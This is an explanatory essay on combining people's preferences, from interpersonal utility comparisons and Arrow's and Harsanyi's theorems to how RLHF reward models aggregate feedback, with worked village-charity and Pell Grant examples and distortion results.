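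Machine-learning researchers often choose whom to ask by how much useful data each person provides. The Stanford slides illustrate how this can go wrong with an AI assistant that learns to help academics review conference papers. One reviewer, a senior professor with few classes to teach, writes 800 words per paper. Another, a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week and writes his reviews at midnight, writes 400. The designers conclude that the professor is more thorough and collect more data from her. The assistant learns her style and helps her more, so she uses it more and supplies still more data. The junior researcher finds it unhelpful and stops using it.

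In the slides' illustrative model, a 10 percent advantage for one group grows to 40 percent after 15 rounds of this. The designers could set a minimum number of questions for each group, including junior reviewers and people writing in a second language, but they would then need more questions in total to reach the same average quality.

Asking people about whom the model is least certain seems fairer, but it can miss those about whom the model is confident and wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More*, tried to find these people. In their set-up, a model guesses which of two answers each person would prefer, and the researchers can afford to check only a fifth of the guesses. They estimate the error in each guess by comparing it with the predictions of three other models:

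Estimated error = m × (1 − p)² + (1 − m) × p²

Here p is the main model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers answer A, and m is the average of the other three models' estimates. If the main model is undecided, with p at 0.5, the estimated error is 0.25 whatever m is. If the main model is confident, with p at 0.9, but m is 0.3, the estimated error is 0.57. Ding and colleagues would therefore check the confident guess, whereas a method that looked only for uncertainty would check the undecided one.

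They can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the data represent badly, or to a group that the designers choose. Each person gets a score out of 100 for how well the data represent their preferences. In one setting, the same improvement counts about 56 percent more for someone who scores 80 than for someone who scores 90. The table shows the scores for one of the four main datasets, which contains profiles of people from Africa. The chosen group was a random tenth of the profiles.

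| How the researchers chose which guesses to check | Everyone | Worst-represented tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Where the model was least certain | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| By estimated error, with equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| By estimated error, with extra weight for the chosen group and the badly represented | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

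Checking the least certain guesses improved the average more than checking at random, but the worst-represented tenth gained almost nothing extra, and in the European dataset they did very slightly worse than under random checking. Checking by estimated error helped everyone, including the worst-represented, even before the researchers gave anyone extra weight.

Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of the chosen group, a tenth of the profiles, without also favouring badly represented profiles. The group's score rose by 9 to 10 points across the four datasets, but the group received over a third of the checks. The average score across all profiles fell, as did the score of the worst-represented tenth. Adding weight for badly represented profiles reduced these losses and left the chosen group with a smaller gain.

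The researchers then trained a model on the data. Training with a fifth of the guesses checked achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement from checking all of them. Changing the weights had little effect at this stage, and mattered less than changing how the researchers chose which guesses to check. In the two datasets where they compared four sets of weights, the trained model's scores for people in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points. Choosing guesses to check by estimated error instead of at random or by uncertainty made a difference of at least 0.37 points.

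These datasets contained profiles with synthetic preferences, and the researchers simulated asking questions by revealing answers already in the data, so every profile answered every question. The junior researcher who writes his reviews at midnight might not. If a method sent him more questions because the model captured his preferences poorly, it would add to the workload that had kept him out of the data.

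## Comparing the strength of preferences between people

Even when a helper knows whose preferences to count and what those people want, they may want different things. Suppose a charity can pay for one project in a village: a clinic, a round of cash gifts or a school. Only three people have a stake in the choice. The charity has measured each person's utilities using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which is based on choices between gambles.

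| | Clinic | Cash | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cara | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 19 | 12 |

If the charity adds up these numbers, it will hand out cash. But it could double all of Cara's numbers and still describe her preferences just as well, because the size of the units is arbitrary. She would make the same choices, and the totals would now be 26 for the clinic, 22 for the school and 19 for cash.

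Other multipliers give other results. If the charity multiplies Cara's numbers by m, the totals are:

Clinic = 10 + 8m

Cash = 19

School = 2 + 10m

Cash ranks first if m is below 1.125, the clinic if m is between 1.125 and 4, and the school if m is above 4. We can't tell from people's choices which value of m is right.

Adding a constant to Cara's numbers would raise all three totals equally and so would not affect this decision. The constant would matter if the charity wanted to help whoever was worst off, because the charity would then need to compare how well off people are, not only how much they gain. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call comparisons of gains "unit comparisons" and comparisons of how well off people are "level comparisons".

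### Robbins's scepticism

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Other economists had claimed that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man increases total satisfaction, because people care less about each extra pound as they get richer. Robbins accepted that one person might care less about each extra pound as he got richer, but denied that this showed how a rich man's satisfaction compares with a poor man's. A few years later he repeated a story about a Brahmin who told an official in India that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy for the Brahmin, but thought that no evidence could prove him wrong. Robbins was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as everyone understood that this was an ethical assumption.

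Many economists decided to avoid such comparisons, and this approach was dominant around the middle of the twentieth century, according to *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014). They could still recommend any option that everybody preferred. This does not help the charity, because the villagers disagree about every pair of projects. A majority vote would use only their rankings, so it would ignore that Ana likes cash almost as much as the clinic.

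Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons between people are obviously true. If Donald gives $5 to a charity that supplies mosquito nets, he loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain. A hedonist could explain this by comparing the two people's experiences, and an objective-list theorist by comparing their circumstances. It is harder to explain on the constitutive view, which starts with a separate preference ranking for each person and no obvious way to connect the rankings.

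Robbins could reply that the example shows only how widely people share an ethical assumption. Even so, it would be strange for a helper to ignore a comparison that hardly anyone doubts. The comparison doesn't have to be exact. If the charity is confident that Cara has two to three times as much at stake as Ana and Ben, it should build the clinic, because the clinic is the better choice for every m in that range.

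### Giving everyone the same scale

The charity could rescale each person's numbers so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 10. The villagers' numbers already have this form, so cash wins under this method. The charity could instead equalise the variances, which measure how widely each person's utilities spread around their average, by dividing each person's numbers by their standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 4.5 for Ana and 4.3 for Ben and Cara. Cash would still win, with a total of about 4.3 compared with 4.1 for the clinic and 2.8 for the school.

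The results of both methods depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone proposes a rubbish tip next to Ben's house. Ben prefers the clinic to the tip as strongly as he prefers cash to the clinic. Ana and Cara each think the tip is exactly as bad as their least favourite project. The charity now has to score cash at 10, the school at 6, the clinic at 5 and the tip at 0 to fit Ben's new range between 0 and 10.

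| | Clinic | Cash | School | Tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total without the tip on the list | 18 | 19 | 12 | |
| Total with the tip on the list | 23 | 19 | 16 | 0 |

The clinic now ranks above cash, although nobody has changed their view of either and nobody wants the tip. Equalising the variances reverses the ranking in the same way.

These methods also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake. The school might give Cara's daughter her first chance to learn to read, while the clinic would only shorten Ana's walk to the doctor. Each woman's scale would still run from 0 to 10. Equal scales are easier to defend as a way to give people equal influence, as voting does, than as a measure of how much each person would gain.

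### Willingness to pay

Economists often compare strengths of preference by asking how much each person would pay. But that amount depends on how much people would miss the money as well as how much they want the thing. Suppose the villagers' original utilities happened to be comparable, so that cash really was the best project and the school the worst. Ana and Ben are poor, and each would lose 1 unit of utility by giving up $10. Cara is rich and would have to give up $100 to lose 1 unit. The table shows the most each would pay to get a project instead of their least favourite.

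| | Clinic | Cash | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | $90 | $0 |
| Ben | $0 | $100 | $20 |
| Cara | $800 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | $900 | $190 | $1,020 |

The school now comes first. Measuring preferences in dollars gives Cara's preferences ten times the weight of the others', only because she is richer. Similarly, a wealthy family might offer far more than the $204 that IDinsight's respondents in Ghana and Kenya would pay to protect a child, without caring more about the child.

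Defenders of this method can point out that Cara could compensate the others. If the charity built the school instead of giving out cash, Ana would lose the equivalent of $90 and Ben $80, while Cara would gain the equivalent of $1,000. If she paid Ana slightly more than $90 and Ben slightly more than $80, all three would be better off. The charity does not need to compare preferences between people if Cara actually pays, but if she doesn't, two poor people lose so that a rich one can gain. Greaves and Lederman argue that economists who ask only whether the winners *could* compensate the losers are making an implicit comparison, since they in effect treat an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone, however rich.

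The charity could correct the bias by counting each of Cara's dollars as ten cents, which would put cash back in first place. But to choose that weight, it would need to know that a dollar matters ten times as much to Ana as to Cara, and Robbins thought nobody could verify that kind of comparison.

### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey, Koen Decancq and other economists have developed a measure called equivalent income, which reflects both what people have and what they care about. Adler and Decancq explain it in *Well-Being Measurement* (2021). The researcher chooses a reference level for health and any other goods besides income. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with those reference levels, she would find exactly as good as her actual life.

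Suppose the reference level is perfect health. A driver earns $40,000 and has severe asthma, and he would be just as content with $28,000 and healthy lungs. His equivalent income is $28,000, and he would pay the $12,000 difference for a cure. A healthy cleaner's equivalent income is the $30,000 she earns, so she counts as better off than the driver. If he minded his asthma less and would pay only $5,000 for a cure, his equivalent income would be $35,000 and he would count as better off than she is.

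Equivalent income is less biased towards the rich than adding up what people would pay. For example, a lawyer who earns $200,000 might offer $60,000 for a cure, when a labourer with the same illness, who earns $10,000, could offer only $2,000. A helper who went by willingness to pay would treat the lawyer. Their equivalent incomes are $140,000 and $8,000, so a helper who gave priority to the worse off would treat the labourer. But a helper who wants to add up gains must still decide how much an extra dollar of equivalent income is worth at each level, which Adler and Decancq accept is a value judgement.

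The comparison also depends on the choice of reference level. Suppose Dora and Emil are both healthy and both earn $30,000, but Dora cares more about her health. If the reference level is perfect health, they count as equally well off. If it is severe asthma, the researcher asks what income each would need to be as well off with asthma as they are now. Dora might need $60,000 and Emil only $35,000, so Dora would count as much better off, although neither of their lives has changed. Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert defend perfect health as the reference level, arguing that when nobody is ill, incomes are enough to compare how well off people are, and how much they would mind being ill is irrelevant.

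Equivalent income respects each person's ranking of income against health, but it ignores everything else about their preferences, including their intensity. The charity could use it to find out which of the three villagers was worst off, but would need a further assumption to learn how much more Cara wants the school than Ana wants the clinic.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons between people from preferences themselves, by broadening what preferences can be about. The struggling artist who might become a banker had extended preferences about which values to have. Extended preferences can also be about which person to be. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating fish. Harsanyi thought people could form such preferences through "imaginative empathy", picturing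 themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes, upbringing and values.

A charity worker could use gambles to put her extended preferences on a single scale. Suppose she scores being Cara at 0.9 if the village gets the school and 0.5 if it gets cash, and being Ana at 0.8 if it gets the clinic and 0.6 if it gets the school. Cara's best and worst projects are 0.4 apart, and Ana's are 0.2 apart. If Ben's are also 0.2 apart, m is 2 and the charity should build the clinic.

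Another worker might give different scores. Harsanyi believed that well-informed people would all agree. He argued that if one person prefers an adventurous life and another a quiet one, their genes and experiences explain the difference. Once the description of each life includes whatever caused the person's tastes, everyone should rank the lives the same way.

Greaves and Lederman reject this argument, using an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. Their upbringings may explain the difference. But Olga's upbringing also makes her prefer being an academic with an academic's upbringing to being a banker with a banker's, so including the causes in the descriptions of the two lives does not remove their effect on her preferences.

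Such disagreements can lead to a contradiction. Suppose one plan lets Olga and Neil keep the careers they chose, and another makes them swap.

1. Olga prefers keeping her career, so Olga is better off if they keep their careers than if they swap.
2. Everyone would rather be Olga after a swap than Neil without one, so Olga after a swap is better off than Neil without one.
3. Neil prefers keeping his career, so Neil is better off if they keep their careers than if they swap.
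4. Everyone would rather be Neil after a swap than Olga without one, so Neil after a swap is better off than Olga without one.

The four comparisons form a circle, which requires Olga to disagree with Neil about which career would be better for someone with his tastes. Greaves and Lederman think she could. She might have so little respect for a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would rather they were frustrated.

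A defender of Harsanyi could let other people's extended preferences override Neil's preferences about his own life, but this would abandon the constitutive view. Alternatively, she could say that one life is better than another only if no informed and rational person disagrees. In a country of millions, someone will disagree about almost any two people's lives, so this would leave hardly any comparisons. She could also guarantee agreement by saying that people are fully rational only if they prefer the better life, but this is circular, because the better life is supposed to be the one that rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences cannot provide the comparisons that the constitutive view needs. They suggest looking instead at where options come in each person's own ranking, which is close to giving everyone the same scale. Another possibility is to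 accept strength of desire as a basic fact, as people seem to do when they say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does.

Adler has a different objection to Harsanyi. He doubts that Sue Dean, born in 1980, can have a sensible preference about being Cleopatra, because nobody born in the first century BC could have been Sue. Greaves and Lederman think this worry is misplaced, since people can prefer things they know to be false. A patient who knows she will stay ill, for example, can prefer to be well. Adler also points out that a preference about being someone may have little to do with that person's well-being. Someone who believes in punishment might prefer being a criminal who goes to prison to being one who escapes, although prison is worse for the criminal.

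Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. To compare two lives that Cleopatra might have led, Sue asks which she would want for Cleopatra if she cared only about Cleopatra. She can't compare Cleopatra with Shakespeare this way, because nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. In such cases Adler asks her to judge which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that this defeats the purpose, since a judgement about who is better off is not a preference. They are right that such judgements can't save the constitutive view. But a helper who holds the evidential view can use evidence other than preferences, and has some reason to trust these judgements when informed and sympathetic people agree.

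Adler and Decancq describe a more definite procedure from Adler's later work. The charity chooses one set of circumstances so good, and another so bad, that it is willing to treat people as equally well off in each, whatever their preferences. The bad circumstances score 0 for everyone and the good ones score 1. Each person's preferences among gambles then determine where the three projects fall between 0 and 1. If Ana's and Ben's best and worst projects are 0.02 apart on this scale and Cara's are 0.06 apart, m is 3 and the clinic wins. Unlike with equal ranges, adding a rubbish tip to the options would not change the result, because the end points do not depend on the projects. But the charity has to defend treating people as equally well off at the end points. A great fortune might delight one person and embarrass another, so they might not be equally well off with it.

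### An experiment with life satisfaction

Researchers who average people's answers to life-satisfaction surveys assume that a step from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9, and that each step is worth the same to everyone. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025). They recruited 300 people to match the British population in age, sex and party support. Participants read about five imaginary people's jobs, relationships and physical fitness, and guessed each person's life satisfaction. The median guesses were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

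Participants also chose between these lives in two settings, and a random subset did so before making their guesses. In a medical setting, they could keep one life for certain or take a gamble that might lead to a better life or a worse one, sometimes death. In a policy setting, they could give everyone the same life or choose a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they did not know whether they would gain or lose. Each gamble began with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. If a participant refused, the chance fell in steps, down to 1 in a million.

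If someone is indifferent to taking a gamble when the chance of the worse outcome is p, the loss matters (1 − p)/p times as much to them as the gain. In the medical gambles, the typical participant refused a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome but accepted 1 in 5. The researchers took a value between these, about 0.32, as the point of indifference, so the loss mattered about 2.2 times as much as the gain. In policy gambles that did not involve death, the typical participant refused 1 in 5 but accepted 1 in 10, so losses mattered about 6.1 times as much as gains.

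Excluding the gambles that involved death, 79 percent of participants were averse to personal risk, 87 percent were averse to inequality, and 73 percent were more averse to inequality than to risk. Neither attitude was related to their politics. Cooper and colleagues applied these results to Britain, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. According to the average of participants' utilities in the policy gambles, the country would be just as well off if everyone scored 6.53. The equivalent score based on the medical gambles was 6.99.

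This is good evidence that people do not treat all steps on the scale as equal. How unequal they are is less certain, because people may give too much weight to tiny risks. When the researchers adjusted for this with the most extreme estimate they had, the largest gap between the average and the equally good uniform score shrank from 1.76 points to 0.36.

The experiment does not show whether a step on the life satisfaction scale is worth the same to different people. The imaginary lives help to check that participants use the numbers from 0 to 10 in similar ways, but each participant's gambles show only how that person values the steps relative to each other. To calculate averages, Cooper and colleagues divided each person's utilities by their standard deviation across Britain's actual distribution of life satisfaction, which they describe as giving everyone equal "voting" power. The data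 did not determine this scale, and they acknowledge that the choice of distribution is open to question. They also calculated results from the median participant's utilities, which avoids the need for a common scale but ignores how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

The policy gambles come closer to the charity's problem, because participants had to weigh some people's losses against other people's gains. If they had cared only about their own prospects, they should have been as willing to accept inequality as personal risk, since they were equally likely to end up in the worse position. Most were less willing to accept inequality. They may have thought inequality bad in itself, in which case their answers partly reflect a moral view, not just what life satisfaction is worth to each person. The setting or order may also have mattered, since one kind of gamble was medical and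 the other political, and everyone did the medical ones first. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may have taken more care with others' lives because they were unsure what those others would want.

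## Combining preferences into one decision

If the charity doesn't trust any method of comparing how strongly Ana, Ben and Cara feel about the three projects, it can still use each person's ranking of them.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Cash | School |
| Ben | Cash | School | Clinic |
| Cara | School | Clinic | Cash |

Ana and Cara prefer the clinic to cash, Ana and Ben prefer cash to the school, and Ben and Cara prefer the school to the clinic. Each project therefore loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785. If the charity holds two votes in a row, the project that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides the result. When the villagers first vote between the clinic and cash, the clinic wins and then loses to the school. When they first vote between cash and the school, cash wins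 and then loses to the clinic.

The charity could instead use the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. Each project gets two points for every first place, one for every second place and none for a third. This doesn't help here, because all three projects score three points.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. In its modern form, his theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into a ranking for the group, when there are at least three options. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

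- Generality: the rule works for any rankings people might have, and the group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

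Majority voting fails on generality because the village's cycle is not transitive. The Borda count fails on independence. If Cara comes to prefer the clinic to the school but still ranks cash last, the clinic has four points and cash still has three. The clinic moves ahead of cash even though nobody has changed which of those two they prefer.

The village's rankings can also show why the theorem is true. Suppose a rule lets Ana and Ben have their way whenever they agree.

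1. Ana and Ben both prefer cash to the school, so cash ranks above the school.
2. If the clinic also ranks above the school, Ana has prevailed over both of the others, because only she prefers the clinic to the school.
3. If the clinic does not rank above the school, then cash must rank above the clinic. In that case Ben has prevailed over both of the others, because only he prefers cash to the clinic.

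Either way, one person has overruled everyone else on some pair of projects. By independence, that person will get their way on the same pair whatever anyone thinks of the remaining project, and a further argument extends this power to every pair. The same reasoning shows that any group of two or more that gets its way when its members agree contains a smaller group with the same power. The Pareto principle makes the whole village such a group, so repeating the argument eventually leaves a dictator, one person who gets their way on every pair whatever the others want.

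Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can meet its conditions for every possible set of rankings, but majority voting can still work for some sets. If the villagers disagreed only about how much to spend on a clinic, and each preferred amounts closer to their own ideal, majority voting would produce no cycle and the median ideal would win.

Knowing how strongly people prefer each option can avoid the impossibility, but only if those strengths can be compared between people. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains when the charity knows each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but cannot compare them. If it can compare gains, it can add them up and rank the options by their totals. Such a ranking never forms a cycle, an option that everyone prefers always has a higher total, and the ranking of the clinic and cash depends only on people's utilities for those two. If the villagers'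 original numbers are comparable without rescaling, this method picks cash.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Adding is only one way to use comparable utilities. In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to single it out. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group's preferences satisfy them too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant:

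Group utility = a × u(Ana) + b × u(Ben) + c × u(Cara)

If the group also sides with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, the weights a, b and c can all be positive.

An even chance of the clinic or cash shows why the theorem holds. The clinic is worth 10 to Ana and cash 9, so this lottery is worth 9.5 to her. It is worth 5 to Ben and 4 to Cara. The group also follows expected utility theory, so its score for the lottery must be halfway between its scores for the clinic and cash. Now suppose another project were certain to give the villagers 9.5, 5 and 4. Everyone would be indifferent between it and the lottery, so it would have to get the same score. In general, whenever everyone's utility is the same fraction of the way from one option to another, the group's score must be too. Only a weighted sum, with or without an added constant, has this property.

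The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to the group. Suppose the charity has a single dose of a medicine that Ana and Ben need equally. If giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, Harsanyi's conditions imply that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to Ana. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome for Ben from never having a chance, and that the charity should score the two differently.

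Sen questioned whether the utilities in Harsanyi's total measure well-being. Suppose Ana and Ben dislike gambling with their well-being, and the utility that represents each person's choices between gambles is the square root of that person's well-being. One policy gives Ana 100 units of well-being and Ben none, and another gives them 36 each. The unequal policy produces more well-being, 100 units compared with 72, so a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible would choose it. But its utilities add up to 10, and those of the equal policy add up to 12, so an equally weighted sum of utilities favours the equal policy. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports utilitarianism only if utilities inferred from gambles measure well-being. Some of his defenders accept that they do, because they doubt that "how much better" means anything apart from the risks a person would reasonably take.

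The theorem also does not determine the weights. The charity could give Cara's utilities any positive weight and still meet all of Harsanyi's conditions, so it cannot choose a project from the theorem alone. Harsanyi wanted to weight everyone equally on a common scale, but he had to rely on extended preferences to find that scale.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. When people disagree about them, even the Pareto principle can mislead. Suppose the charity offers to drill for water on the boundary between Ana's land and Ben's. Depending on the rock, drilling will create a spring on one side and dry up the well on the other. Whoever gets the spring will gain 10 units of utility, and the other will lose 15. Ana is 80 percent sure that the spring will be on her side, and Ben is 80 percent sure that it will be on his. Each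 of them expects to gain:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5

Both want the charity to drill, so by the Pareto principle it should. But if their utilities are comparable, drilling is certain to do more harm than good, since one of them will lose 15 and the other will gain only 10. Each wants the drilling only if they are more than 60 percent sure of getting the spring, and they can't both be that sure unless they disagree about the rock.

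The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". He also proved that when people differ in both their beliefs and their tastes, a group usually cannot satisfy both the Pareto principle and expected utility theory unless one person dictates its choices. In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. Under that rule, the charity would not have to act on Ana and Ben's agreement. It could pay for a survey of the rock and ask them again, in line with the case for informed preferences.

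### Priority to the worse off

Adding up people's well-being gives a gain the same weight whoever receives it. Many people think a gain matters more when it goes to someone badly off, which Derek Parfit called the priority view. A charity can apply this view by first transforming each person's well-being with a concave function, such as the square root, which rises more and more slowly, and then adding up the results.

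Suppose Ana's well-being is 4 and Cara's is 64. The charity can either raise Ana's to 16 or raise Cara's to 81.

| | Ana | Cara | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Ana | 16 | 64 | 80 | 12 |
| Help Cara | 4 | 81 | 85 | 11 |

The plain sum favours helping Cara, who would gain 17 units while Ana would gain 12. The sum of square roots favours helping Ana. A gentler curve, such as raising each number to the power of 0.9, gives less priority to the worse-off person, and the charity would still help Cara. At the other extreme, John Rawls's followers sometimes compare policies only by how the worst-off person fares, which favours Ana no matter how much more Cara would gain.

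Unlike a plain sum, this method gives results that depend on where the scale starts. If the charity had set zero 100 units lower, Ana and Cara would have started at 104 and 164. Their gains would be the same size, but the square roots would add up to 23.58 if it helped Ana and 23.65 if it helped Cara. The charity therefore has to justify where it sets zero.

Anyone who gives priority to the worse off must also give up one of Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose Ana can have a well-being of 36 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 0, and she prefers whichever option has the higher expected well-being. She will choose the gamble, which has an expected well-being of 50. If the charity averages the square roots of the possible results, the gamble scores 5 and the certain option scores 6. The charity would then refuse her the gamble, even though she prefers it and nobody else is affected.

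The charity could avoid this by taking the square root of each person's expected well-being. But suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets 100, with the other getting 0. Each person's expected well-being is 50, so the toss scores about 14.1, while each possible result scores only 10. No group that follows expected utility theory can rank a lottery above all its possible outcomes. People who share Diamond's view of the medicine may not mind, since they already thought the toss was better than either result.

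### How reward models combine preferences

Chatbot developers also combine preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and developers fit a reward model that scores each answer. The developers then train the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. They usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating all the comparisons as if they came from one person.

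Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people who want different things supply unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the average chance that it wins against the alternatives. Roughly, the model fits the data best when the win rate it predicts for each answer matches the actual one, so an answer that wins more often must get a higher score. If equal numbers of people shared Ana's, Ben's and Cara's rankings, each project would win half of its comparisons, and the reward model would score all three the same.

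This can lead the chatbot away from the answers with the highest total utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college and can tell them about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for it. Suppose 80 percent of users come from richer families, and seeing this information instead of other advice costs each of them 1 unit of utility. The other 20 percent gain 10 units each. On average, the information is worth showing:

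0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the other advice wins 80 percent of comparisons. The reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, and the assistant learns not to mention the grant.

More data of the same kind would not correct this. If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4 and the assistant would be right not to mention the grant, but every comparison would come out the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons alone. They also show that the reward model gets the order right when people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers, because the Borda count and average utility then agree. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition,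 because opinions about the grant are much more spread out than opinions about ordinary advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not think average utility is always the better guide. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the students who need the grant but would also limit the influence of a few fanatics. The researchers propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree, though developers would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

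*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count picks a different winner from the majority. Two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Red scores 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would favour red, although three of the five like blue best. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. Including a poor answer that hardly anyone wants can therefore change which of two good answers a chatbot learns to give.

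It also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, blue would still score 6, but green would score 5 and red only 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who supply comparisons for RLHF could influence a chatbot in the same way.

### How much utility pooling can lose

The Pell Grant example assumed that people always choose the answer they prefer. If they instead choose with the randomness in the Bradley-Terry formula, their comparisons partly reflect how strong their preferences are. The richer students, who barely mind the information, would pick the answer that includes it 27 percent of the time, and the poorer students would pick it almost every time. That answer would then win about 42 percent of comparisons instead of 20 percent, which is closer to the right result, but it would still lose.

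Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this randomness to calculate how much utility pooled comparisons can lose. They define distortion as the highest average utility that developers could achieve if they knew everyone's utilities, divided by the average that a method actually achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose what they prefer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most:

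(β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) reports that when each person supplies one comparison and everyone gets the same treatment, the best possible guarantee is the same expression without the square. The table gives both for three values of β.

| β | Chance of choosing a perfect answer over a worthless one | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for the Borda count |
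|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because a person who always makes the same choice between two options reveals only a ranking. These guarantees cover worst cases and do not measure how much utility real chatbots lose. RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues show that as developers relax this penalty, the chatbot ends up always giving the Borda winner.

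Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. With the five people and their colours, it would always choose blue. In the village, it would give each project a one-third chance. That is a fair response to a cycle, but it doesn't account for how little Ana would lose by getting cash instead of the clinic.

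Researchers disagree about how badly standard RLHF does. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion can grow exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its subtitle. They analyse a version that limits how large the rewards can get, and focus on the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the chatbot would have given before RLHF. In their analysis, the choice of answers to show people matters as well as the formula, as in the colours example, where adding green to the comparisons changed the winner.

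Whichever method developers use to combine preferences, they are choosing a way to settle disagreements. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this point about all such training objectives and matches common ones to the voting rules they resemble.

### A different answer for each person

Much of the loss comes from giving everyone the same answer. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each type gets a utility of 1 from its preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, while giving each type its preferred answer averages 1. Likewise, an assistant that knew which students came from poor families could tell only them about the Pell Grant. The average gain would then be 2 units instead of 1.2, and nobody would read advice they didn't need.

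Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that learns from one comparison per person and adapts its answers to groups that developers specify in advance. The groups may overlap. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the best single policy for that group would have given it an average rating 8 percent higher than the method did, and 28 percent higher than Nash learning did. The method helps most when people in a group have similar tastes. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the method doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

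*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that models should learn each person's preferences instead of pooling them. If 60 percent of people like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, a model trained on pooled data will serve the 60 percent. Someone in the minority on tone, length and technical detail will be badly served on all three. The paper claims that adapting to each user would help people in the minority without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on a benchmark for personalised writing.

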